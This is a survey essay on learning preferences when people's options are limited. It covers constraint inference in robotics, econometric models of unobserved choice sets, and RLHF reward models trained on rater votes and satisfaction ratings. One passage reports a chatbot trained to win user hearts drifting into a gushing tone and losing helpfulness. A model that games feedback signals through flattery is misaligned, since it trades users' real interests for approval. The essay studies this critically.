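Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate small changes to an expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat them as probably forbidden because the expert didn't make them. On five simulated robot tasks, this cut constraint violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with an earlier method. They then replaced the true reward with a learned one. Matching the true reward's values wasn't enough, because the method depends on how the reward changes as behaviour changes. When they also trained the model to match the true reward's slopes, violations fell on every task, in one case from 133.5 to 51.1 steps in a thousand. But that training requires the true reward, which nobody has for a person such as a cleaner. The paper still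 lists the need for a known reward as a limitation.

Other researchers infer shared constraints from people with different goals. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start from the idea that drivers with different destinations obey the same rules of the road. Their method doesn't require knowing anyone's destination. It treats every mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as unsafe, and they prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

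Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate people's tastes as well as their constraints. They simulated ten walks by someone who likes grass and ten by someone who likes rocks, on a small grid with water that neither could cross. Their method groups the walks by taste and marks a square as forbidden if doing so makes the full set of walks more likely. Its error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Grouping by taste probably explains little of that improvement, because in a separate test the error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two. The method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden just because nobody had walked there.

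Both methods assume that everyone faces the same constraints, which is false in the town. Shah and colleagues' method can mark an option as closed only if nobody took it. Since 20 percent of people can take bookkeeping and many of them do, the method would never mark it as closed, and would attribute the effect of the missing bus to a difference in taste. Lindner and colleagues' method would count bookkeeping as available to everyone if it had data from the whole town, but would rule it out if it had data only from the people without a bus. Liu and colleagues treat learning from groups with different constraints as a separate problem from learning from people who share the same ones.

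The most promising evidence comes from watching choices in several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In its example, every reward function that fits perfect behaviour in one small world also fits in a second, but some that fit in the second don't fit in the first. A learner trained only in the second world may therefore fail in the first. Tests on 200 random layouts confirmed that the ambiguity depends on the layout.

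The town has the same structure, since only the people with a bus reveal how they rank all three jobs. Their choices are a poor guide to what the others want if some wishes have faded. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing a person in more environments doesn't help when their rationality is unknown, so the approach also assumes that people are noisily rational.

Uncertainty can also provide useful variation. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a suspected heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would act alike, and their choices would reveal nothing about their preferences. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the probability at which a doctor starts treating shows how they weigh a missed heart attack against needless treatment. Under some conditions, a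 researcher can recover that trade-off even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence, so the method might also work for people who notice only part of what is relevant to a decision. But it requires a choice between options, like the doctor's choice to treat or not, and the cleaner has only one job open.

The board can learn from a change in pay that bookkeeping is closed to her, but it can't learn how much she wants the job until it opens. Suppose the bus and childcare arrive, and in the first week she does four days of bookkeeping and one of cleaning. If the board had stayed at 50 percent, it would now be 95 percent sure that she prefers bookkeeping. If it had counted five earlier days of cleaning as free choices, it would still be 88 percent sure that she prefers cleaning. If it had counted a year of 250 working days that way, it would need about 540 more days of her new choices, or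 more than two years, to get back to even odds. To avoid this, the engineer only has to record the date when the job opened and treat the earlier days as ones when she had a single option.

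## Estimating option sets and preferences together

For most people in the town's log, nobody recorded when a job opened to them, or whether it ever did. The job board then has to estimate their option sets from the same choices it uses to estimate their tastes. The economist Charles Manski built hidden option sets into the standard model of choice in 1977, and econometricians still start from his formula:

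P(i) = Σ π(S) × P(i | S), summing over every option set S that contains i

Here π(S) is the share of people who have option set S, and P(i | S) is the chance that someone with that set picks option i, which we can calculate with the logit rule. The share of the town that holds a given job therefore depends both on how many people could take it and on how much those people wanted it.

Suppose a share q of the town could not take the bookkeeping job and everyone else could choose among all three jobs. People without the option never choose it, so bookkeeping's observed share of 13.3 percent would rise to 13.3/(1 − q) percent if everyone could take it. Cleaning and care work would split the rest 73 to 27 as before, and the log of the ratio of bookkeeping's share to cleaning's again gives the gap in value.

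| Assumed share without bookkeeping (q) | Share who would take it if everyone could | Implied value of bookkeeping minus cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | −1.56 |
| 50 percent | 27% | −0.70 |
| 70 percent | 44% | +0.09 |
| 80 percent | 67% | +1.00 |
| 85 percent | 89% | +2.37 |

Every row reproduces the observed shares of 13, 63 and 23 percent exactly. The shares rule out only values of q above 87 percent, because 13 percent of people did take the job. Econometricians call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of this data could single out one answer.

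Real cases have many more unknowns. Three jobs allow seven possible option sets, and twenty jobs allow more than a million. So an analyst needs data or assumptions beyond the choice shares, and the methods differ mainly in which ones they use.

### Recording what was open

The most direct remedy is to record people's option sets. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) point out that some sets are missing from the data only because nobody recorded them, such as the colleges that admitted a student or the hospitals a doctor offered a patient. They cite researchers who filled such gaps with stock counts from vending machines and surveys of the price quotes drivers had received. The town could do the same with job offers, bus timetables and nursery places. A survey showing that 80 percent of people can't reach the offices would identify the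 fourth row of the table as the one that applies.

Records of which jobs were open to a person are weak evidence of their consideration set, which contains only the alternatives they noticed and thought about. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, advise treating eye movements and search rankings only as correlates of consideration, since a person can look at an option without weighing it up.

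People who have an option may also differ in their preferences from people who don't. *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* (2025), a study of cigarette sales in China, reviews research on firms that choose strategically what to stock. If shops stock what the neighbours already buy, the people with the widest access to a product are also those who like it most. Similarly, an accountancy firm may open its office where bookkeepers live. Even if we knew exactly who could reach that office, we still wouldn't know how much everyone else wanted to work there.

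*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) treats the options a person has chosen before as the set they choose from now, however their real set was formed. This avoids listing every possible set, which is impractical for choices such as travel routes. As before, the logit rule lets the board rank the jobs someone has done without knowing what else was open to them. But the method can't compare jobs for a woman who has only ever cleaned, and it goes wrong if a job someone once held is no longer open to them.

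### Changes that affect access but not taste

An analyst can also look for an event that opened a job to people without changing how much they wanted it. Suppose a new bus route reaches 40 percent of the town, none of whom could take bookkeeping jobs before, and the share of the town working as bookkeepers then rises from 13 to 40 percent. The extra 27 points came from the newly connected people, so about two-thirds of them took the job. If the people who already had access had the same taste for it, about 20 percent of the town must have had access before, because two-thirds of 20 is about 13. This gives the analyst both q and the taste without a record of anyone's option set.

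This reasoning relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a variable affects choices through only one channel. The assumption would fail if the council had sent the bus to the district that campaigned for it, since those residents would be keener on office work than people in other districts.

A pay rise for bookkeepers tests the other channel because it makes the job more attractive without making it easier to reach. Suppose the rise adds 3 to everyone's value for bookkeeping. If everyone had access to the job, the share choosing it would rise from 13 to 76 percent. If 80 percent lacked access, the share would reach about 19.5 percent, and no pay rise could push it past 20. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) describes the general version, in which a subsidy large enough that almost everyone would prefer an option shows what proportion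 of people consider it.

But higher pay might also cover a taxi or a childminder, which would make the job possible for some people as well as more attractive. The share would then rise above 20 percent, and the analyst would underestimate how many people had been unable to take the job before. For this reason, economists make opposite assumptions about prices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, suggest that in many settings a price rise shrinks the set of goods people can afford without changing their preferences. A well-known study of American computer sales assumed that prices affect what buyers want but not which computers they know about. For a household with little money, a price probably affects both what it wants and which options it has.

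Some of the published restrictions look doubtful for poor people in particular. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of English hospitals that assumed distance influenced which hospitals a doctor offered but not which one the patient preferred. For a patient without a car, distance might influence both.

### Watching the same people choose again

A log that follows individuals over time contains more information than a table of the share of people choosing each option. Suppose 13 percent of the town does bookkeeping on any given day. If everyone can take the job but few like it, 35 percent of people will do it at least once over three days, and only 0.2 percent will do it on all three. If 80 percent of people can't take the job and the rest like it, 19 percent will do it at least once and 6 percent on all three days. So if many people pick an option occasionally, it is widely available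 but seldom anyone's favourite. If a few people pick it constantly, it is rarely available but popular with those who have it. Aguiar and Kashaev turn this idea into a general method.

The method needs at least three choices from each person, and each person's option set must stay the same throughout. With only three choices per person, the population must also have no more distinct option sets than there are options. One case that works is nested sets, as when a cyclist can reach every restaurant a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach every restaurant a cyclist can. With more choices per person, the analyst can drop the limit on the number of sets. Seven choices each would be enough for the town's three jobs.

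The method's main advantage for studying deprivation is that it allows any relationship between people's option sets and their tastes. Its main practical drawback is that it needs a lot of data. In simulations with three choices per person and five nested sets, it found all five sets in 29 percent of runs with 2,000 people and in 93.5 percent of runs with 50,000. It is also slow for large menus, taking under a minute with five options and about six hours with ten, so a job board would have to group its listings into broad types.

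Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to the breakfast cereal purchases of 47,509 American households, using three consecutive shopping trips for each. They sorted cereals into five groups and divided the households into 34 markets. About 40 percent of households considered all five groups, and about 16 percent considered only one. About 58 percent considered Quaker, and about 80 percent considered each of the other groups.

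They then estimated how strongly price affects choice. A model that assumed everyone considered everything gave a price coefficient of −16.11, where a more negative number means greater sensitivity to price. That figure fit neither kind of household, since the coefficient was −5.84 for those that considered all five groups and −56.46 for those that considered everything except Quaker. The table shows how this assumption affected estimated price elasticities in the largest market. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1 percent price rise cuts a brand's sales by 2 percent.

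| Brand | Assuming everyone considers all five | Allowing for different option sets |
|---|---|---|
| Store brand | −1.98 | −0.98 |
| General Mills | −2.34 | −1.39 |
| Kellogg | −2.03 | −1.08 |
| Quaker | −2.40 | −0.70 |
| Other brands | −2.25 | −2.35 |

The usual assumption roughly doubled the estimated sensitivity for three brands and more than tripled it for Quaker. No outside measure of the true elasticities exists to check these estimates against, and the corrected estimates assume that prices don't change which brands people consider.

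Tastes also differed between households with different option sets. In the same market, households that considered all five groups bought Kellogg most often (35 percent of purchases), while those that ignored Quaker bought "other brands" 65 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed sets and tastes were unrelated would have missed this.

The method's weakness is how it decides that an option is outside someone's set. It assumes that people choose each of their available options at least some of the time, and in practice it drops any option that a group picks less than 1 percent of the time. Aguiar and Kashaev call the 16 percent of households that considered only one brand "super loyal", but those households' shops may have stocked little else. In the town, the method would correctly find a large group that never does bookkeeping, but it would report the job as closed to them even if they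 could take it and hated it.

### Uneven responses to price changes

Asymmetric responses to price changes are another clue. In standard choice models, where everyone considers every option, a small rise in the price of plan A sends as many people to plan B as the same rise in the price of plan B sends to plan A. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that these two numbers can differ when prices also affect attention, and that the difference measures how much attention changes.

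Their simplest case is a person who stays in a default insurance plan unless its price rises enough to make them shop around. Suppose 10 percent of people are in a rival plan. A one-dollar rise in the default's price adds 0.3 percentage points to the rival's share, but a one-dollar rise in the rival's price adds only 0.1 points to the default's share. Dividing the 0.2-point difference by the rival's 10 percent share gives 0.02, so each extra dollar on the default's price increases the number of people who shop around by about 2 percent. To get from this change to the total number who shop around, they assume either that everyone would do so if the default became expensive enough, or that a particular curve links the default's price to the share who shop around.

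In a laboratory test, participants chose from subsets of ten goods, and the researchers knew which goods were in each subset. From the choices alone, the method recovered both how often each good had been available and what the participants preferred. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance scheme for older people, where more than 90 percent of members keep the same plan each year. If members were paying full attention, moving them automatically to cheaper plans would achieve nothing, because they would opt out to avoid the trouble of changing. But the estimates showed a lot of inattention. Moving everyone gave negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 gave large ones.

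The method works better for people who overlook options than for people who can't reach them, because it detects limited option sets only when prices change those sets. The town's bus doesn't run more often when bookkeepers' pay goes up, so responses to pay would be symmetric whether or not 80 percent were shut out of those jobs. The method also assumes that the unseen causes of attention are unrelated to the unseen causes of taste.

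Tight budgets can bias the test in the opposite direction. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which everyone considers all three options, but money left over is worth twice as much with one of them. One cross-price effect is then exactly twice the other, even without inattention. A price change is most likely to alter the value of leftover money for poor households, so the test could misclassify the effect of their tight budgets as inattention.

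### Accepting a range instead of a number

If none of these assumptions is believable, the analyst can report every answer that fits the data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes this approach as starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range of answers.

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that everyone had some minimum number of options. Suppose everyone in the town had at least two of the three jobs. Then nobody was forced into their least favourite, and since 63 percent of people clean, at most 37 percent can rank cleaning last. This holds however the option sets arose, even if they depend on taste. But the assumption doesn't narrow down how many people would choose bookkeeping from the full menu. That share could be anywhere from zero, if the 13 percent who do it all lacked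 a job they liked better, to 100 percent, if the 87 percent who do other jobs all lacked bookkeeping.

The analyst can learn nothing with this method if any number of people may have had just one option. A weaker version lets the analyst set a limit on how many did. If up to 20 percent of the town had only one job open to them, at most 46 percent can rank cleaning last. Once the limit reaches 63 percent, the analyst can learn nothing from the data about how people rank cleaning.

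Barseghyan and colleagues tested the approach on 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each chose a deductible, the amount it would pay towards a repair before the insurer paid the rest. The company offered $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, but the researchers didn't know which of these each household had considered. They assumed that each had considered at least three, and that households weigh costs by their probabilities and dislike risk to varying degrees.

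Even with such weak assumptions, the data did not fit well with every household choosing from all five deductibles. The company charged the same extra premium to go from a $250 deductible to $200 as to go from $200 to $100, although the second step buys twice as much cover. A household that found the first step worthwhile should have taken the second too, so $200 was the wrong choice for virtually everyone. Yet 15.2 percent chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. This is easy to explain if some of those households overlooked either the $100 or the $250 deductible. The way choices varied with prices and accident risk also broke rules that would hold if everyone had all five options.

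Explaining the overall pattern requires at least 76 percent of households to have had fewer than five options, and at least 11 percent to have had only three. Both figures rest on the further assumption that the number of options a household had was unrelated to its attitude to risk, its prices and its chance of an accident. The results also depend on the model of how people weigh risk, since a household that miscalculated would look like one with a missing option.

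When the researchers allowed for smaller option sets, they found that the data fit much lower risk aversion than many earlier estimates. They considered a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000, and calculated how much more than the expected loss of $100 an average household would pay to avoid it. Their range was $62 to $307, while a well-known Israeli study that assumed people chose from the full set of options estimated $267. Two models that specified exactly how option sets arose gave about $116 and $213, with very narrow ranges. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households being almost indifferent to risk. They don't rule out higher risk aversion, because the top of the range is above the Israeli estimate.

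Barseghyan and colleagues suggest lack of cash as one explanation for small option sets. A household without $1,000 in savings may have ignored the $1,000 deductible because it couldn't have paid it. An insurer that assumed the household had considered every deductible would conclude that it was unusually risk-averse and might go on selling it expensive cover. The study doesn't show how many households were in that position.

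### When access and taste go together

In the town, people without a bus may have stopped wanting office work, and people who wanted it badly may have moved closer to the offices. In either case, access and taste would be correlated, which is a bigger problem for some methods than for others.

| Method | What it assumes | If access and taste are related |
|---|---|---|
| Recording option sets | The record covers what people noticed as well as what was open | Shows who lacked a job, but not how much they wanted it |
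| An outside change in access | The change has no effect on taste | Shows the tastes of the people it reached |
| Repeated choices | Option sets stay fixed, and are few unless the log is long | Still works, but counts any job a person never picks as closed |
| Uneven price responses | Prices affect attention, and its unseen causes are unrelated to taste | Can give the wrong answer |
| A minimum set size | Everyone had at least that many options | Still works, but the range may be too wide to use |

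For deprived people, the first two rows are the most useful together. Records show which jobs were closed to whom, and a new bus route or nursery shows what some of those people do when a job becomes open to them. If neither source is available, a wide range is a more honest basis for the town's budget than a precise figure from the fourth row.

Some decisions don't require the town to separate access from taste. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that an analyst who knows how demand varies with prices and income can work out how much compensation people would need after a price change, as long as option sets stay the same. The proof treats each option a person doesn't consider as one they consider but like less than all the others, which changes neither their choices nor the compensation. The result helps when the town raises bus fares on existing routes. It doesn't help the town decide whether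 to run a bus to the offices, because the new route would change the option sets, and it could benefit a woman who couldn't reach the job but not one who hated it.

Even a perfect estimate of everyone's option sets and tastes would recover only their present preferences. It would correctly put the value of bookkeeping at −1 for the cleaner whose wish has faded.

The cleaner's option set still matters if the town has chosen to aim at capabilities. *Estimating capabilities with random scale models* uses the same kind of choice model to measure Italian women's freedom of movement from what they actually do. The researchers want to estimate the option set, and they have to account for tastes to do so. By that measure, the cleaner lacks a job option that other people in town have, whatever she now thinks of bookkeeping.

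## Training reward models on pairwise comparisons

A developer who collects votes on chatbot answers knows the option set, because the developer chose it. Suppose the town adds a chatbot to its job board and pays residents to help train it. The cleaner types "How could I work office hours with two small children?" Answer A tells her to ask a relative to mind the children, and answer B suggests evening cleaning shifts. She picks A, and the developer logs her question, both answers and her vote.

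The developer then trains a reward model, here a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs one number, the score. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded votes as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score, and the formula is the logit rule with two options. It predicts that A will get 73 percent of the votes if A scores 1 more than B, and half if the scores are equal.

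An option set can be known and still be poor. Suppose the town also funds childcare places for working parents, but neither answer mentioned them. An answer C that explained how to apply might have suited the cleaner far better, but her vote between A and B is no evidence about C. Her vote also doesn't show whether A was any good. As with the town's jobs, the choices show only how much better one option is than another, so the votes could be the same whether A and B were both excellent or both useless.

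A chatbot can draft several answers and send the one that a reward model scores highest. On a hard question every draft may be bad, and the reward model then picks the least bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that raising the number of drafts from 1 to 32 more than doubled the number of unacceptable answers that got through.

The reward model might still score C highly if raters had rewarded practical answers to other questions, but raters can only reward the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. Existing methods of collecting comparisons couldn't capture that variety because the answers offered were too alike. The paper proposes generating deliberately different answers, which greatly improved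 how well training methods learned people's differing preferences.

### Differences that raters miss

Even with a good answer on the screen, a rater can overlook what makes it better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a vote this way:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better A would seem to the rater if she weighed everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier, zero or more, that sets how much that difference affects her vote. The default covers influences that don't scale with quality, such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format.

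Suppose two answers about the childcare scheme are identical except that one gives last year's deadline, a mistake worth 3 on the score scale. With attention at 0.1 and no default, the log odds of choosing the correct answer are 0.3, so 57 percent of raters choose it. Two answers that differ by 0.3 would also split raters 57 to 43 if attention were 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.3 in both cases, so raters appear nearly indifferent to the serious mistake. Xing proves that votes alone can't distinguish the two cases, however many votes there are. Even if the developer knew the level of attention, finding out which answer is better would take roughly 100 times as many votes at 0.1 as at 1.

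If raters consistently prefer the kind of advice they have heard before, Bradley-Terry scores can fit their votes perfectly, and that preference becomes part of the reward. The preference can then do harm without worsening the fit.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A explains the childcare scheme accurately in dense official language, B gives plain and fairly useful advice, and C gives plain but bad advice. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but they struggle to compare either with A. The table uses 0.4 for Xing's scale factor and assumes each pair gets the same number of votes.

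| Pair | True difference | Attention | Raters who choose the better answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds from these votes put A 0.4 above B, A 0.4 above C, and B 2 above C. No set of scores can reproduce all three, because the first and last would put A 2.4 above C. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to prefer B to A, although most raters chose A over B.

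Xing looked for the same kind of contradiction in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around any loop of models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. The contradictory part made up 4.2 percent of the pattern in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where a single score explained the votes. Chance alone would produce a figure that high less than 1 percent of the time. But the misfit is small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win. Xing concedes that pooling different people and questions could create such loops, so the test doesn't show that inattention is the cause.

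### Raters who have no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback), ask whether raters' responses are preferences at all. They distinguish four types:

- Non-attitudes: the rater has no view but answers anyway.
- Constructed preferences: the rater builds a view on the spot, so it changes with the wording.
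- Measurement artefacts: the response reflects a fault in the process, such as a misread task.
- Genuine preferences: the response reflects what the rater values, though the view may not be fully settled.

They tested for these in PRISM, a large set of conversations and ratings from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 44 cases, one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers judged 25 of these cases to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled view.

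They then measured what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters, using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which about 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. They counted a rater as consistent if her scores varied less among requests involving the same kind of harm than among requests picked at random. The more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6 percent of requests.

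That figure may overstate the effect of the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. The total of 28 is about 18.7 percent of 150, so the headline figure seems to combine the two. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11 percent of verdicts. The dataset has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show whether the filtered verdicts were better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

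### Why a settled low expectation passes

Suppose the chatbot does show the cleaner the answer about funded childcare, next to the one about asking a relative. She picks asking a relative, because everyone she knows who asked the council for help was turned down. She would vote the same way next month, with different wording, or with the answers in the opposite order. On questions about debt or housing, she would also choose advice to rely on family over advice to rely on officials. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking votes for consistency across repeated items, wording, order and related questions, and hers would pass every check. A developer who weighted votes by consistency would give hers full weight.

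Suppose her neighbour voted for the relative in the first session, then got a childcare place, and voted for the council scheme in the second session. The neighbour fails the repeat test. A filter could therefore drop the rater who has just learned what is possible and keep the one who hasn't.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the developer meant something else. They recommend comparing how different groups respond to the same item and interviewing raters about their reasons. Interviews would probably help with the cleaner too, since she could easily state her reason if asked.

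Low expectations do less harm in pairwise votes than in single-answer satisfaction scores. If the cleaner is easily pleased and values every answer 1 point higher than other people do, the extra point cancels when the formula subtracts one score from the other. Her expectations distort a vote only when they affect one answer more than the other, as does her belief that official help is for other people. That belief might be true. If the council refuses nearly every applicant, asking a relative is the better advice, and the developer has to learn that from the council's records rather than from more votes.

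Agreement among raters doesn't rule out bias if they share the same low expectation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters under prolonged stress. If stress persistently shifts judgements in one direction, neither averaging more votes nor quality checks based on agreement will remove the shift. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet, but the statistical point applies equally to a low expectation that a whole neighbourhood shares.

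### Who the raters are

The people who trained early chatbots were few and mostly well educated. Kirk and colleagues compare five early studies. In two, every rater lived in the United States, and in a third, every rater lived in Britain. The study behind OpenAI's InstructGPT was one exception. Only 19 of its raters answered a survey, with 22 percent from the Philippines and 22 percent from Bangladesh. About 89 percent of the 19 had a degree, so raters from poor countries weren't necessarily poor. Less is public about recent models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 refer to data work platforms that engage and manage the workers.

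PRISM was an attempt to widen the pool. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, but 48 percent lived in the United States or Britain. Of the 88 living in Africa, 86 were in South Africa. No participants lived in India, Nigeria, Bangladesh or Pakistan. All spoke English and took part through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and only 43 (3 percent) had left school before finishing secondary education. The survey had questions on employment and education but none on income. When *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) needed many PRISM comparisons from individual countries, it used data from seven, including Chile and Canada, none of them low-income.

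Community Alignment, the dataset released with the study of 15,000 people, has better coverage of two large middle-income countries, India and Brazil. India accounts for 192,696 of the preference pairs that *PALMs* (2026) built from the dataset, more than Brazil, France, Italy or the United States. The dataset's participants came from YouGov's survey panels, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such platforms have limited global coverage.

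Another approach is to generate the comparisons from survey data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned a nationally representative values survey from 92 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, so far for 20 countries. Such a survey can reach people who would never join an online panel. But it records their general values, so an automated process has to infer which chatbot answer those values favour.

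The choice of raters affects whom a model serves well. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans pick a language model for everybody. An all-white group's choice suited the whole population slightly better than a representative group's choice, but it left non-white people worse off.

Direct evidence about raters from deprived groups is scarce. In *PluriHarms*, income didn't significantly predict how harmful people found a request, and in Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis neither income nor education predicted inconsistency. Both results come from a small group of American online workers judging danger, and neither shows how poor people judge whether advice would help them.

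The closest evidence comes from *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India. Participants read conversations with Max, a chatbot that prescribed medicine, and Verity, one that refused to. Many found Max more credible because it behaved like the doctors they knew. One participant found Verity less believable because it "gives more options to the patient unlike a typical Indian doctor". A reward model trained on such reactions would favour prescribing, and the raters might well be consistent in preferring it. These reactions show how past service can make people distrust an answer that offers them more, though the participants weren't necessarily deprived.

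### Changing what raters see and report

A developer could add a third answer to each comparison, written by someone who knows what the town offers. If every rater sees the same reference answer and its score is fixed at zero, all other scores are relative to it. If residents of one district regularly vote against the reference answer while others vote for it, the developer can send an interviewer to that district. But someone has to know of a better answer and write it down, and raters may pay less attention to each answer when they have three to read.

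Rho and Lee instead let raters reject all the answers. The logit rule treats rejection as another option, with a score of zero. An answer counts as good enough if it scores above zero, meaning that more raters would choose it than reject everything. In a test based on the sentiment of film reviews, a system that used this threshold let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable answers. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its makers discarded those cases before training.

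This remedy brings back the leniency of people used to poor service, which pairwise votes cancel out. Suppose everyone values an answer at 1, but accountants have an acceptance threshold of 2 and cleaners have a threshold of 0. Shown that answer alone, accountants would accept it 27 percent of the time and cleaners 73 percent. The answer would score −1 with accountants and +1 with cleaners. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the question but not with the rater, so a model trained mainly on cleaners' responses would rate the answer as good enough.

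Timing each vote could help with inattention. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models and compares those times only within groups, such as one rater's own votes, so a slow phone wouldn't be mistaken for indecision. But timing wouldn't reveal a settled expectation, because the cleaner may reject the council scheme in a second.

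Asking raters what they want can capture some of what pairwise votes miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a pairwise vote doesn't record the rater's reason, the strength of her preference or any wish that neither answer brought to mind. They analysed what PRISM's participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up most, in 49 percent of responses, but some people meant cited sources and others meant expert opinion. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people's general priorities were a poor guide to the concrete features they rewarded, though their requests for shorter or longer answers did match their ratings. Even when asked directly, the cleaner can't request a scheme she has never heard of.

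Recording what has happened to her may be more useful. The developer could ask whether a rater has ever applied for council help and how it went, then compare the votes of raters who got a childcare place with those of raters who never applied. Like the 20 percent of the town who could always take bookkeeping jobs, those who got places may differ from the rest in other ways, but an answer they strongly prefer is a good candidate for the reference answer.

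Using only the experienced raters would be a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that choosing raters for their expertise can exclude everyone who lacks it. The cleaner may know nothing about the scheme, but she can tell the developer that the application requires a payslip and her employer pays her in cash.

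## Adjusting satisfaction ratings for what people expect

Most people who use the town's chatbot will only ever see one answer at a time, which they can heart, score out of five, or ignore. Some companies already train on reactions like these. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did so with its AI chatbot, whose users can leave a heart on a reply. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained versions of the chatbot to score well on that model and on helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, but its tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness score fell. The chatbot began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when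 training pushed too hard for hearts.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a ranking model now used by Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model learns from viewers' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The app asks on about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers answer less than 2 percent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The researchers still value these answers above clicks and watch time, which they consider indirect and noisy. As a check, they confirmed that viewers who answered "satisfied" had also engaged with that video more than they usually did. This suggests that the answers are sincere, but it doesn't show what standard viewers used to judge their satisfaction.

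### Why worse care can earn a higher score

A satisfaction score is usually an expectation-anchored rating, which measures an experience against what the rater expected rather than a fixed standard. Suppose the town has two clinics, and their patients give three stars when a visit is as good as they expected, adding or removing a star for each point of quality above or below that.

| Clinic | Quality of care (0 to 10) | What its patients expect | Stars |
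|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Station Road | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Hillside, a year after hiring a better nurse | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A recommender that ranked clinics by star rating would send people to Hillside, where the care is worse. If Hillside then improved and its patients came to expect the improvement, its rating would drop, and a manager whose pay depended on the rating would lose money by improving care.

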